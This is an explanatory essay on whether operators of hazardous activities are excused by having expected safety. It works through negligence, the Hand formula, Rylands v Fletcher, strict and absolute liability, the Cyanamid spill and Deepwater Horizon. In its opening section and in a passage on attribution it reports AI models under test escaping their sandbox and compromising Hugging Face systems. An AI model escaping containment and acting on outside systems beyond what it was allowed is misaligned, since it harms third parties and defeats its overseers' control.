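# Does expected safety excuse harm? Responsibility for hazardous activities and frontier AI tests

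## What the excuse claims and the terms needed to judge it

In law and moral philosophy, an excuse is a reason to blame someone less, or not at all, for harm they did. After an accident, people who run hazardous activities often offer the excuse that they expected the activity to be safe and meant to contain the hazard. People have offered versions of it after burst reservoirs, oil spills, nuclear tests and trading losses. How much this excuse should count became a pressing question in July 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), AI models that OpenAI was testing that month escaped their sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

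"Operator" here means the person, company or state that runs a hazardous activity and can stop it or change how it runs.

### Predicting safety and meaning to contain

Suppose a company keeps a tank of acid next to a vegetable farm. It builds a concrete wall around the tank, high enough to hold all the acid. Before the acid arrives, its engineers flood the enclosure with water for a week and find no leaks. Eight months later the tank splits, and the acid eats through a joint in the wall that the water hadn't damaged and ruins the farm's soil.

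"We expected it to be safe" is a claim about probability. It means that before the event the company estimated that serious harm was unlikely. This estimate, called predicted safety, can be checked against test records, the failure rate of similar tanks, and any warnings the company received. When the company says "We meant to contain it", it is describing its intention. It wanted the acid to stay inside and installed containment, a physical or technical barrier that keeps a hazard away from outsiders. The evidence for that intention is in drawings, budgets and orders to staff.

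Either claim can be true without the other. A company that builds no wall because it is sure the tank will never split predicts safety but doesn't try to contain the acid. A company that builds a cheap wall and privately gives it a one-in-three chance of holding means to contain the acid but doesn't expect to succeed. The claims can even conflict. A company that walls in a tank of acid must have thought about acid getting out, so the wall that proves its good intentions also proves that it foresaw this kind of accident. An operator that pleads containment therefore can't easily claim that the harm was unimaginable.

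### Blame, payment, punishment and permission

After the leak, people will want to know whether the company is to blame, whether it must pay the farmer, whether the state may punish it, and whether it may keep storing acid there. These are separate questions because their answers depend on different facts.

Blame depends on how the company behaved and what it knew or should have known. A company that never tests its wall is careless even if the tank never splits, in which case there is no damage to pay for. (Whether luck of that kind should affect how much we blame someone is the problem that philosophers call moral luck.)

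A person or company can owe compensation without being at fault. In 2019, the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability for New Technologies recommended this kind of liability for some automated machines. In one of its examples, a factory robot's sensors malfunction, and the robot leaves the building and runs into a passer-by on the street. The group thought the passer-by should be able to claim compensation from the factory without proving that anyone there was at fault. Similarly, the company can owe the farmer compensation even if it was unlucky rather than careless, because the soil is just as dead and the company chose to put acid next to a farm.

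Criminal punishment usually requires more than carelessness. Courts mostly look for a guilty state of mind, such as an intention to do harm or a conscious decision to ignore a serious risk, although legislatures have created some offences that need neither. A company that says "we meant to contain it" is denying that it wanted the acid to escape, so the excuse is most useful against a criminal charge. It helps much less when the only dispute is over paying for the damage.

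Permission to continue depends on how dangerous the store will be from now on, not on the company's past conduct. A blameless company may have to close its store because the accident has shown the design to be bad, while a careless one may be allowed to reopen once it has repaired the wall and replaced the manager.

### Negligence and the Hand test

Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care, judged by what that person could have known beforehand. This definition doesn't specify how much care is reasonable, and the best-known way to decide that comes from a court case about a sunken barge.

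On 4 January 1944, two men from a tug in New York harbour adjusted the lines that held a tier of six barges to a pier. The lines soon gave way, and the barges drifted downriver until one of them, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in her. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept her afloat. But the bargee, who was supposed to look after her, had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak and she sank with her cargo of flour. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether her owner had been careless in leaving her unattended.

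Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if she did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner owes a precaution, and is negligent without it, if

B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula, but he noted that P varies with place and time, and rises when a storm threatens or when tugs are constantly shifting barges in a crowded harbour. Against this risk, he weighed the bargee's need to go ashore sometimes. The court required only that the owner have someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse for his absence. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

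Part of the ruling bears directly on containment, because tying a barge to a pier is a way of containing it. The Second Circuit held that having tied the barge properly is "not in all cases a sufficient answer" when the bargee is missing. In a busy wartime harbour, the owner could expect somebody to mishandle the lines sooner or later. When a reasonable person would expect a barrier to fail occasionally, a second precaution is needed in case it does.

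Suppose an escape from the acid store would do $20 million of damage, and a second wall would cost $50,000 a year and stop any escape. Dividing B by L gives a break-even probability of 50,000 / 20,000,000, or 1 in 400. The company owes the second wall if the yearly chance of an escape without it is higher than that.

The engineers' water test points to a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year. P × L is then $20,000, well below $50,000, and the company can leave the second wall out. But they tested with water, and the tank holds acid. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the test was no guide to how the wall would behave, and that in this case the yearly chance of an escape is 1 in 10. Then

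P = (0.99 × 0.001) + (0.01 × 0.1) = 0.00199

or about 1 in 500. P × L comes to $39,800, and the company still doesn't owe the wall. Raise the doubt about the test from 1% to 2%, however, and P becomes 0.00298, P × L becomes $59,600, and the company is negligent if it does not build.

Predicted safety affects the calculation only through P. Even if the chance that the test misled the engineers is only 1%, that possibility accounts for half of P, and a confident operator is likely to leave it out. The formula does not include good intentions, so the first wall counts only to the extent that it lowers P, whatever the company hoped it would do.

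A small P isn't enough by itself either. If the acid could reach a city's drinking water and do $2 billion of damage, the break-even probability falls to 1 in 40,000, and the engineers' 1 in 1,000 looks alarming. In 1966 the Privy Council in London, ruling on an appeal from Australia, likewise accepted that a reasonable person guards against even a very small chance of harm if the harm would be great enough.

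If the second wall would only halve the chance of an escape, B should be compared with half of P × L, because that is all the expected harm the wall would prevent. Precautions can also hurt third parties, say by sending floodwater onto someone else's field, and Perry (2024) finds that courts are very reluctant to count such harm. Perry also reports that, on the predominant view, the Hand formula is meant to give people an incentive to behave efficiently. Someone who thinks of negligence mainly as a wrong done to the victim may object to weighing the damage to the farmer's soil against the cost of the company's concrete at all.

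### Honest, reasonable and correct predictions

This leaves open which value of P should go into the formula. The company has an estimate, a careful outsider might have another, and the true figure may differ from both.

A prediction is honest if the operator believes it. It is reasonable if a careful person in the operator's position could have reached it using the information such a person would have gathered. It is correct if it matches the real chance of harm.

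Honesty alone has not been enough since at least 1837. In the English case that Casebriefsco's *Vaughan v. Menlove* summarises, Menlove built a hayrick near the edge of his land. Over five weeks people told him repeatedly that it was a fire hazard. He replied that he had insurance and would chance it, though he did build a chimney through the rick as a precaution. The rick caught fire and the fire damaged the cottages nearby. Menlove's side argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted in good faith and to the best of his own judgment. The court refused, and kept to the standard of ordinary prudence. (It's not obvious that Menlove had an honest prediction of safety to defend. "I'll chance it" sounds more like a man who knows the odds and has passed them on to his insurer.)

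The wording of the modern American rule includes the same standard. Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* reprints the definition of negligence from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law on civil wrongs. The definition's main factors match Hand's: the "foreseeable likelihood" of harm, its "foreseeable severity", and the burden of precautions. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the operator's position could have expected harm of that type, so the relevant P is the probability a reasonable person would have used.

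Foreseeability has other uses too. Zipursky (2009) traces it through three parts of the Restatement's treatment of negligence: breach (whether the defendant took too little care), duty (whether the defendant owed any care), and proximate cause (whether the harm is closely enough connected to the carelessness). An operator who says "nobody could have foreseen this" might be making a point about any of the three, so it helps to ask which.

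A reasonable prediction can be wrong, and the acid company's may have been. If 1% was a fair level of doubt about the water test, the company acted reasonably in leaving out the second wall, even if the test was worthless. The leak doesn't prove the prediction wrong. If each tank has a 1 in 500 chance of an escape each year, an operator with 500 such tanks should expect about one escape a year.

What the leak does is change the odds from here on. Before it, the company gave a 1% chance to the possibility that its test was worthless. An escape in the first year is a hundred times more likely if the test was worthless than if it was sound, so by Bayes' rule the 1% rises to

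(0.01 × 0.1) / 0.00199 ≈ 50%

even before anybody examines the broken joint. If the company rebuilds to the same design, the chance of another escape next year is about 1 in 20, and P × L is roughly $1 million. The company was not negligent in building the store as it did. It would be grossly negligent to build it that way again. This is why a good answer on blame leaves permission to continue wide open.

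Whether an estimate is reasonable also depends on how hard the operator looked for risks. A company can't make its estimate reasonable by declining to test the wall, since a careful person would have tested it. But test results can become evidence in court, which gives operators a motive to know less. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expects the threat of liability to discourage leading AI developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own systems. He finds this especially disturbing because society relies heavily on them to discover those risks.

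### Strict liability and residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the operator has taken reasonable care. For the acid store with one wall and 1% doubt, it is $39,800 a year in expected damage. Under a negligence rule, the farmer bears that cost because the company has taken reasonable care. Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm whether or not the operator took reasonable care, subject to limited defences. Under that rule, the company would bear the $39,800 instead.

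Switching from negligence to strict liability does not lead the company to build the second wall, because it still won't spend $50,000 a year to avoid an expected $39,800 a year in damages. But the switch may affect whether the company keeps the store at all. If the store earns $30,000 a year before damages, it is worth running under negligence but would lose money under strict liability, so the company would do better to close it.

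Whether that result is good depends on who else benefits from the store. If the town's waterworks also saves $100,000 a year by having acid nearby, and the company collects none of that saving, then strict liability closes a store that does more good than harm. Negligence takes such benefits to outsiders into account, which Ramakrishnan gives as one reason to prefer it as the main rule for developers of general-purpose AI models. The argument seems right but incomplete, because under negligence the farmer bears the damage to his soil while the waterworks saves money.

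Strict liability and fault liability can both apply to one accident. The Expert Group on Liability for New Technologies gives the example of a retailer that keeps flying its delivery drones in a foreseeable storm until the wind brings one down on a passer-by. The retailer may be strictly liable for the ordinary dangers of drones and also at fault for not grounding them. The group did not think novelty alone justified strict liability. In 2019, its main candidates for strict liability were things like vehicles and drones that move about in public spaces.

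### Attribution and control

The acid store has a single owner, so it is clear whose leak it was. When other people are involved, as they often are, a court needs a rule of attribution, which decides whose act a harmful act counts as. The *Anna C* case depended partly on such a rule. One of the men who adjusted the *Anna C*'s lines was a harbormaster employed by the Grace Line, the company that had chartered the tug. The Grace Line said that he had no authority to judge whether the lines were good enough. But his testimony showed that such checks were part of his job, and the Second Circuit held the company responsible for his mistake, although he had been free to use his own judgment. An advocacy group now makes a similar claim about software in a suit against OpenAI, calling the company "responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following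 Hugging Face hack*).

Operators in this position often add that what happened was out of their control, but "control" has at least three meanings. It can mean the power to start or stop an activity, such as filling or draining the acid company's tank. It can mean power over the details, such as how full the tank is, which valves are fitted and who works the night shift. Or it can mean the ability to prevent harm at the moment the wall gives way. The acid company had the first two kinds of control but not the third.

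"It was out of our control" is usually true of the moment of harm, but that is usually the least important sense of control. Someone at the drone retailer could have grounded the fleet that morning, even though no one there could have done anything about the gust of wind.

The different kinds of control can also belong to different people. The Expert Group on Liability for New Technologies gives the example of a self-driving car whose owner decides when and where it goes, while the producer keeps updating its maps and software. The group argues that the more autonomous a system is, the less anyone controls the details of its operation, and that whoever keeps changing its algorithms may have more influence over what happens than the person who switches it on. The group would place strict liability on whichever of the two has more control over the risk.

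## The reservoir in Rylands v Fletcher and liability without fault

Long before Hand wrote down his formula, English courts had to decide whether an operator who was not at fault should pay for the harm caused by an escape. In the leading case, John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks needed water for their cotton mill in Lancashire. Around 1860 they hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir on nearby land, and took no part in the work themselves.

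The land lay above old coal workings. While digging, the builders found five blocked mineshafts but failed to notice how poorly they had been filled. Nobody knew that the shafts led to passages connected to the mine of a neighbour, Thomas Fletcher. When water entered the reservoir, it broke through the shafts under its own weight, ran along the passages and flooded Fletcher's mine. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026), this happened twice, in 1860 and 1861. The inspector of mines then intervened, and Fletcher closed the mine.

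The engineer and the contractor had been careless about the shafts, but English law did not generally hold people responsible for the carelessness of independent contractors they hired. Rylands and Horrocks themselves knew of nothing wrong with the reservoir. Fletcher first claimed negligence. When the Court of Exchequer ruled by two judges to one in 1865 that he had no claim without it, he argued instead that the mill owners should pay even if he couldn't prove that they had been negligent.

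### Keeping it in "at his peril"

On appeal in 1866, the Exchequer Chamber unanimously agreed with him. Justice Blackburn held that anyone who, for his own purposes, collects something on his land that is likely to do harm if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". If it escapes, he is liable for the damage that naturally follows. He can excuse himself by showing that the victim caused the escape, or perhaps that an act of God did (an overwhelming natural event that nobody could have guarded against). Blackburn did not consider this rule new. He compared the case to those of cattle that eat a neighbour's corn, filth that seeps from a privy into the cellar next door, and fumes from an alkali works.

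Blackburn justified the rule on the grounds that the water was harmless while it stayed on the mill owners' land, that they knew it would do damage if it reached a neighbour's, and that it would not have been there without them. This fairly describes any hazard that needs containment. An owner who argues that he meant to contain the hazard has already conceded most of what Blackburn's rule requires.

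The mill owners appealed again, to the House of Lords, and lost. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), Lord Cairns approved Blackburn's rule but limited it to "non-natural use" of land. He illustrated the distinction with two mining cases. In one, water had drained by gravity from a higher mine into a lower one, and the lower owner had no claim, because it was up to him to leave a barrier. In the other, the higher owner had pumped up extra water, which ran into his neighbour's mine, and he had to pay although he had not been negligent. Cairns treated the reservoir like the second case. Lord Cranworth said more bluntly that the owner is responsible "however careful he may have been, and whatever precautions he may have taken".

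So Rylands and Horrocks had to pay although they were not personally to blame. Nobody was trying to punish them, and Fletcher's action was for damages, so it did not put the reservoir out of use. The judges in the House of Lords' *Transco plc v. Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003), a later case about a leaking pipe, noted what the legal historian Brian Simpson found when he went to look at it for an article he published in 1984. The reservoir was still in use, with room for more than four million gallons. (It was also still leaking, according to the UK Human Rights Blog.)

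Simpson's article also explains why the judges may have been so severe about a mill pond. In March 1864, while the case was going through the courts, the Bradfield Reservoir near Sheffield burst and killed about 250 people. Lord Cairns, then a barrister, advised on compensation after the disaster.

### Foreseeing the harm but not the route

For a while some judges came close to reading "at his peril" to mean that nothing the operator believed beforehand could matter. In 1908 the Court of Appeal made a Bristol tram company pay for damage to plants in a nursery garden, caused by fumes from the creosoted wooden blocks between its rails, even though people had paved with such blocks for several years without any known harm. A lower court judge had likened creosote to a wild animal.

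The House of Lords rejected that reading in *Cambridge Water Company v. Eastern Counties Leather plc* (1993). A tannery in Sawston used a solvent, perchloroethene, to degrease pelts. Until 1976 its workers tipped the solvent into the machines from 40-gallon drums and regularly spilled a little on the concrete floor. At least 3,200 litres got into the ground, though anyone would have expected the spills to evaporate. The solvent sank through the chalk until a denser layer stopped it about 50 metres down. It lay there in pools and slowly dissolved into groundwater that moved about 8 metres a day towards a borehole 1.3 miles away.

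The Cambridge Water Company bought that borehole in 1976, after tests showed the water was wholesome. Seven years later, an analytical chemist who tested water for the company found the solvent in his own kitchen tap water. By then a European directive had set a limit far below the level he found. The company stopped using the borehole and developed another source. The Court of Appeal awarded it more than £1 million.

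The House of Lords overturned the award. The trial judge had found that the only danger a reasonable supervisor at the tannery would have foreseen before 1976 was that fumes from a large spill might overcome somebody. Nobody could have predicted contaminated drinking water a mile away. Lord Goff, who gave the main judgment, held that an operator is liable under the rule only for damage of a type that was reasonably foreseeable. The operator is liable for such damage even if it took all reasonable care to prevent the escape.

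As the UK Human Rights Blog points out, an operator can be liable without having foreseen how the hazard would escape. Rylands and Horrocks had no idea that old passages joined their reservoir to Fletcher's mine, but anybody can foresee that a large body of escaping water will cause flooding. The excuse "nobody could have foreseen this" therefore fails if it refers to the way the hazard got out, though it may be a complete defence if it refers to the kind of damage the hazard could do once it was out. The acid company could not use that defence, because ruined soil is a foreseeable result of an acid escape.

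By the time of the trial, everyone knew what the solvent could do to drinking water, and pools of it were still dissolving under the tannery. The water company could argue that the tannery should pay for damage from then on. Lord Goff rejected this because the solvent had sunk beyond the tannery's control before anybody understood the danger. On this view, strict liability depends on what the operator could have foreseen while it could still do something about the hazard. That seems fair to the tannery, though it leaves the water company to deal with contamination it didn't cause.

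He also warned against drawing lessons about damages from cases in which the victim only wants the court to order the activity to stop. By the time a court considers such an order, the defendant knows about the harm, so it no longer matters whether he could have predicted it. An operator who could not have predicted the harm can therefore avoid paying damages but still be ordered to stop.

### Exceptional danger and extraordinary use

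The pipe in Transco supplied water to a 66-flat tower block owned by the local council in Stockport. The pipe cracked in 1992, though the council had not been careless, and leaked unnoticed for a long time. The water soaked an old landfill site and then a railway embankment, which collapsed and left 27 metres of high-pressure gas main unsupported. Transco, which owned the gas main, spent £93,681 on repairs and sued the council under the Rylands rule.

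It lost. Under Lord Bingham's restatement of the rule, the operator's use of the land must be extraordinary and unusual for its time and place. The operator must also have done something that it recognised, or ought to have recognised, as exceptionally dangerous if there were an escape, "however unlikely an escape may have been thought to be". Piping water to flats met neither requirement.

Lord Bingham's danger test considers only how bad an escape would be if it happened, not its probability, P. Under the Hand formula, a small enough P can excuse an operator from taking a precaution. If the acid company's engineers could prove that the chance of an escape was 1 in 1,000 a year, or even 1 in a million, their proof would help against a claim in negligence but would be irrelevant to whether the acid was dangerous enough for strict liability. The company also could not easily argue that storing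 acid is an ordinary use of land, because Lord Goff had called the storage of substantial quantities of chemicals on industrial premises "an almost classic case of non-natural use", however common it was in the trade.

An operator in England can still avoid liability in several other ways. The rule protects only people with an interest in the damaged land, so if the acid burned the farmer's hands, he would need another ground to claim for that injury. The hazard must also leave the operator's land. In 1942 an explosion at a munitions factory injured a Mrs Read, whom the government had directed to inspect shells there, and she lost her claim because nothing had escaped. A vandal's act or a freak storm can be a defence. Where an Act of Parliament has authorised the works, the operator is usually liable only for negligence, unless the Act provides otherwise. The Bradfield Reservoir was built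 under such an Act, so the people whose land it flooded would not have received compensation under the rule, even though English judges developed it with burst dams in mind.

After listing these limits, Lord Hoffmann concluded that more than a century of intellectual effort had "brought forth a mouse". Counsel could not find him any reported case since the Second World War in which someone had won by relying on the rule. Lord Hoffmann wanted judges to consider whether the victim could reasonably have insured against the damage, as any sensible owner of a gas main would. Lord Hobhouse disagreed about insurance, pointing out that premiums cost money and that nobody thinks careless drivers should stop paying for crashes because some car owners have comprehensive cover. He thought the landowner who creates the danger should bear the cost of insuring against it, because the landowner has complete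 control over it and the neighbours have none.

The judges nevertheless kept the rule and left any expansion to Parliament. Lord Goff had argued that a statute can specify which activities it covers, so operators know whether it applies to them. Parliament had already done this for water companies, which must pay for loss or damage from an escape from their pipes, "however caused". There are a few exceptions, but no general defence for storms or vandalism.

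### Australia and India

Nine years before Transco, in *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), a majority of the High Court of Australia held that ordinary negligence had absorbed the Rylands rule. A contractor's welding had set fire to cartons of insulating material in the port authority's building, and the fire destroyed a large stock of General Jones's frozen vegetables. The majority found the terms "dangerous" and "non-natural" too vague to apply consistently, and thought that most people who could win under the rule could also win in negligence.

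The port authority was still liable, because the majority held that someone who brings a dangerous substance or activity onto his premises has a duty of care that he cannot hand over to a contractor. If the contractor is careless, the occupier is liable. Fletcher would probably have won on that basis too, because the mill owners' engineer and contractor had not taken reasonable care. English and Australian law give different results only when everyone involved was careful, or when the victim can't prove that someone was careless. Lord Walker, another judge in Transco, thought the second possibility important because a person suing a powerful company may have a good claim but little chance of finding out what went wrong inside its premises. It can then be fairer to make the company prove a defence.

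India went in the opposite direction. On 4 December 1985, oleum gas leaked from a Shriram chemical plant in Delhi and reportedly killed a lawyer. A year earlier, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal had killed thousands of people. In *M.C. Mehta v Union of India* (1987), the Supreme Court of India decided that the Rylands rule, which dated from the 1860s, was too weak for such industry. It held that a business carrying on a hazardous or inherently dangerous activity must compensate everyone an accident harms, whether or not the business took care. None of the Rylands exceptions applies, including those for acts of God and acts of strangers. This rule, called absolute liability, covers personal injury and people hurt inside the plant, which the English rule does not.

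Chief Justice Bhagwati reasoned that only the business has the resources to discover and guard against the dangers, and that if it is allowed to run a hazardous plant for profit, it must bear the cost of accidents as an overhead. He added that damages should rise with the size and prosperity of the business, so that they would deter even a large one. Damages set this way go well beyond compensation and look much like punishment, though no criminal court is involved.

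The same court had meanwhile allowed the Delhi plant to restart, subject to safety conditions. The law accepted almost no excuse for the damage, but it still let an operator carry on the activity if it could show it would run the plant better. Some Indian judges later doubted whether the ruling was binding, because the court had left the victims' claims for other proceedings. The Supreme Court nevertheless applied it to polluting chemical works in 1996.

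### The American test

American courts ask whether an activity is "abnormally dangerous". Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the predecessor of the Restatement that now defines negligence, lists six factors for deciding:

- whether there is a high degree of risk of some harm to other people or their property
- whether the harm is likely to be great
- whether reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk
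- how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage
- whether the place is unsuitable for it
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

A court weighs these six factors together and need not find all of them. Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) replaced them with two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Driving is dangerous even when people drive well, but almost everybody does it, so negligence law still governs it.

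Blasting is the standard example of an activity that meets both conditions. Contractors building a tunnel in Brooklyn set off 194 sticks of dynamite about 125 feet from a garage. The garage's owner said the blast had damaged it, but did not try to prove that anyone had been careless. New York courts had previously made blasters pay without proof of fault only if flying rock hit a building, not if the shock wave alone damaged it. In *Spano v Perini Corp.* (1969), the state's highest court extended liability without fault to shock-wave damage. The court did not question the tunnel's value or the lawfulness of blasting, but it held that the blaster should bear the cost of the damage rather than the neighbour.

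Strict liability for blasting doesn't cover every harm the blasting causes. In a Washington case from 1954, blasting more than two miles from a mink farm frightened mother mink into killing their young. The farmer could not recover under strict liability because blasting is abnormally dangerous for its flying debris and violent vibration, and his loss came from the nervous temperament of mink. American law thus has its own version of the limit in Cambridge Water.

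Wild animals are the other standard example, and a much older one. Fridman (1956), in *The Rise and Fall of Rylands v. Fletcher*, describes the orthodox view that the reservoir rule grew out of earlier liability for trespass, nuisance, fire and animals. The keeper of a tiger is liable for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage. Under the traditional rule, the owner of a dog is strictly liable for a bite only if he knew or had reason to know that the dog was unusually dangerous.

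The English case *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957) illustrates the difference. A small dog barked at a trained circus elephant, which ran after it, knocked over a booth and injured the woman inside. Justice Devlin accepted that this elephant was about as dangerous as a cow. The circus still had to pay damages, because the law classed all elephants as dangerous, regardless of the individual animal's character. The owners had reasonably predicted that this elephant was safe, based on good evidence about it, but that was no defence.

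### A chemical spill in a Chicago suburb

Chemicals are harder to classify than tigers. On 2 January 1979, the manufacturer American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of liquid acrylonitrile, used to make acrylic fibres and plastics, into a railway tank car in Louisiana for shipment to New Jersey. Several hours after the car reached the Blue Island freight yard outside Chicago, workers saw fluid gushing from its bottom outlet. CaseBriefsCo's *Indiana Harbor Belt R.R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co* reports that the lid on the outlet was broken and that it took two hours to stop the leak by closing a valve from the top of the car.

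The chemical is flammable and toxic. In his 1987 ruling, *Memorandum and Order*, trial judge Moran put the spill at 2,000 to 4,000 gallons and the number of people evacuated at about 3,000. The Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad, which ran the yard, spent nearly $1 million on decontamination, according to Studybuddy Pro's *Indiana Harbor Belt R.R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co*. The railroad sued Cyanamid both for negligence and for carrying on an abnormally dangerous activity.

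Moran held Cyanamid strictly liable. The yard was next to people's homes, and according to ELR's *Indiana Harbor Belt R.R. v. American Cyanamid Co*, he found acrylonitrile so dangerous that shipping it carried a great risk of serious harm even if a spill was unlikely. This is close to the English approach, which considers the size of the possible harm regardless of how likely an escape is.

Cyanamid appealed, and the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, reversed the ruling in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company* (Posner, 1990). Judge Richard Posner, a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, wrote the opinion. He gave most weight to the third factor on the Restatement's list, whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk. Acrylonitrile does not eat through a properly maintained valve, so he concluded that somebody had been careless about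 the outlet, whether the company that leased out the car, the railway that brought it north, the switching line or Cyanamid itself. If ordinary care prevents such spills, the threat of liability for negligence is enough to make people take it, and strict liability adds little.

The switching line replied, in effect, that nobody should ship acrylonitrile through Chicago. The court was unpersuaded. Railways radiate from big cities, so a route that avoids all of them may be longer and run over worse track, which could make a spill more likely. The toxicity of acrylonitrile also mattered little. Lexplug's *Indiana Harbor Belt R.R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co. Case Brief* explains that, under the holding, the test concerns the danger of the activity, here transport by rail, and not the properties of the substance.

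The weak point in this reasoning is that it treats carelessness as preventable. Any single careless mistake with a valve is avoidable, but across many thousands of shipments some are practically certain, just as somebody in a busy wartime harbour was sooner or later going to mishandle a barge's lines. Posner's approach and the Restatement (Third) both leave that predictable carelessness to negligence law; the Restatement counts only the risk that remains when everyone takes reasonable care. This works tolerably well if the victim can find out who was careless. Posner contrasted the spill with a Washington case in which the court imposed strict liability after a petrol trailer broke loose and exploded, killing a motorist and destroying the evidence of what had gone wrong.

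Evidence of care therefore has a different effect before and after a court has classified the activity. A shipper can avoid strict liability by showing that care makes the shipping of acrylonitrile safe. A blaster can't use the same kind of evidence once the court has put blasting in the strict category, even if he can show that he did everything right. The acid company would want to make the shipper's argument, but its own figures get in the way. Reasonable care doesn't require the second wall, and without it a 1 in 500 yearly chance of $20 million in damage remains. Whether that is a "highly significant" risk is debatable. That reasonable care does not eliminate it is not. (Lawyers now have a similar argument about whether developing the most capable AI models is abnormally dangerous.)

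The shipper's argument is also risky for the operator that makes it. If care is enough to prevent spills, then a spill was most likely caused by someone's carelessness, and the Seventh Circuit sent the case back so that the switching line could try to prove negligence. Cyanamid could still argue that the outlet had leaked even though everyone had been careful. But every accident that happens despite proper care is evidence that proper care isn't enough, so an operator that wins a negligence case this way helps the next victim argue for strict liability.

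## The Deepwater Horizon oil spill and pollution law

American judges decide separately for each activity, such as blasting or shipping chemicals, whether strict liability applies. Congress imposed strict liability for oil spills in US waters by statute in 1990. The largest spill covered by that statute, Deepwater Horizon, came from a well whose operator had told the government a year earlier that a spill was unlikely.

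### BP's prediction and the regulator's exemption

In February 2009, the oil company BP asked the regulator, the Minerals Management Service, for permission to drill two exploratory wells at Macondo, a site under about 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico. BP's *Initial Exploration Plan* (2009) repeatedly described an accidental spill as "unlikely", including in its discussions of water quality, fisheries, fish habitat and seabirds. If oil did escape, BP expected no significant harm to beaches or wetlands, because the site was 48 miles from shore and the company had the means to respond.

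BP also estimated that, in the worst case, a blowout, in which the crew loses control of the well and oil and gas rush out, could release 162,000 barrels a day. Its regional response plan covered 300,000 barrels a day, so BP certified that it could respond to a worst-case spill at Macondo "to the maximum extent practicable". It did not describe how a blowout there might unfold, saying this plan did not require it.

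BP predicted that a spill was unlikely (a low P in the Hand formula) and that it would do limited damage (a low L). It had much less evidence for the low L. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) quotes the staff of the national commission that President Obama later appointed. They found that BP had no tested way to stop a deepwater blowout except drilling a relief well, which is slow. According to HeraldNet's *BP's spill plans badly flawed, analysis shows*, the company's modelling gave a 21% chance of oil reaching the Louisiana coast within a month. After the blowout, a sheen reached the Mississippi delta in nine days.

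BP doesn't seem to have checked the exploration plan very carefully either. The plan puts the well 48 miles from land on one page, about 190 miles on another and within ten miles on a third. This distance was one of BP's two reasons for expecting the beaches to be safe.

US agencies must normally study a project's environmental effects before approving it. They can skip the study if the project falls under a categorical exclusion, a class of activity that does not usually do significant harm. According to the White House Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010), the regulator approved the Macondo well under exclusions dating from 1981 and 1986, before deepwater drilling became widespread. Its environmental reviewers did not analyse what a spill from this particular well might do.

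They relied on broader studies instead. In 2000 the regulator had counted an average of 7 blowouts for every 1,000 wells started, and it later noted that 21% of blowouts spilled oil or drilling fluid. Multiplying the two gives

0.007 × 0.21 = 0.00147

or about 1 in 680 per well, so "unlikely" was a fair word for a spill from one well. Across the whole industry it was not. The regulator itself put the chance of at least one spill of 1,000 barrels or more from leases in the central Gulf at 69% to 86% over 40 years.

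The worse mistake was about how large a spill could be. The regulator did not regard a catastrophic spill as reasonably foreseeable because none had happened in US waters, although it knew that the Ixtoc I well had blown out in Mexican waters in 1979 and leaked 10,000 to 30,000 barrels a day for nine months. CBS News' *BP Didn't Plan for Major Oil Spill* reports that a BP spokesman told reporters after the Deepwater Horizon accident that it was "clearly unprecedented", a claim that is much easier to make if spills outside US waters are left out.

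BP's confidence was normal for its industry. The New York Times' *Industry Claims of 'Proven' Technology Went Unchallenged at MMS* (2010) reports that most of the about three dozen companies still drilling in deep water had given the regulator similar assurances, and that the regulator had accepted them. But an industry's custom is only weak evidence of reasonable care. In 1932 Judge Hand's court held tug owners responsible for not having radios, even though most of their trade didn't have them either.

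### The misread pressure test and the blowout

By 20 April 2010, the contractor Halliburton had pumped cement into the bottom of the well to seal it. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP had hired from Transocean, was preparing to leave the well until BP was ready to produce oil from it. The crew first had to check the cement with a negative pressure test. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) explains that in such a test, the crew displaces some of the heavy drilling fluid that presses down on the oil and gas, then bleeds off the pressure. The pressure stays down if the cement is sound and climbs again if fluid is leaking into the well.

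The pressure climbed again, to about 1,400 pounds per square inch in the drill pipe. A second line into the well showed no pressure, and the crew trusted that reading instead. The Christian Science Monitor's *Gulf oil spill* says the men attributed the high reading to a "bladder effect", an explanation that investigators could find nobody in the industry to confirm. The crew judged the test a success and went on replacing heavy fluid with seawater. The National Academies concluded that this decision to proceed despite repeated signs that the cement had failed caused the accident.

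The estimate of 1 in 680 was a reasonable starting point for a well about which nobody knew anything in particular, but it no longer applied once the crew had a reading that ordinarily indicates a leaking seal. Suppose that stopping to investigate would have cost $1 million in rig time, and that a blowout would cost $20.8 billion, the sum for which BP later settled with the government. Investigating was then worth the money if the chance of a blowout was above 1 in 20,800, and nobody who saw that reading could reasonably have put the chance so low. BP's excuse is weakest here, because an operator that has predicted safety must revise the prediction when new evidence comes in.

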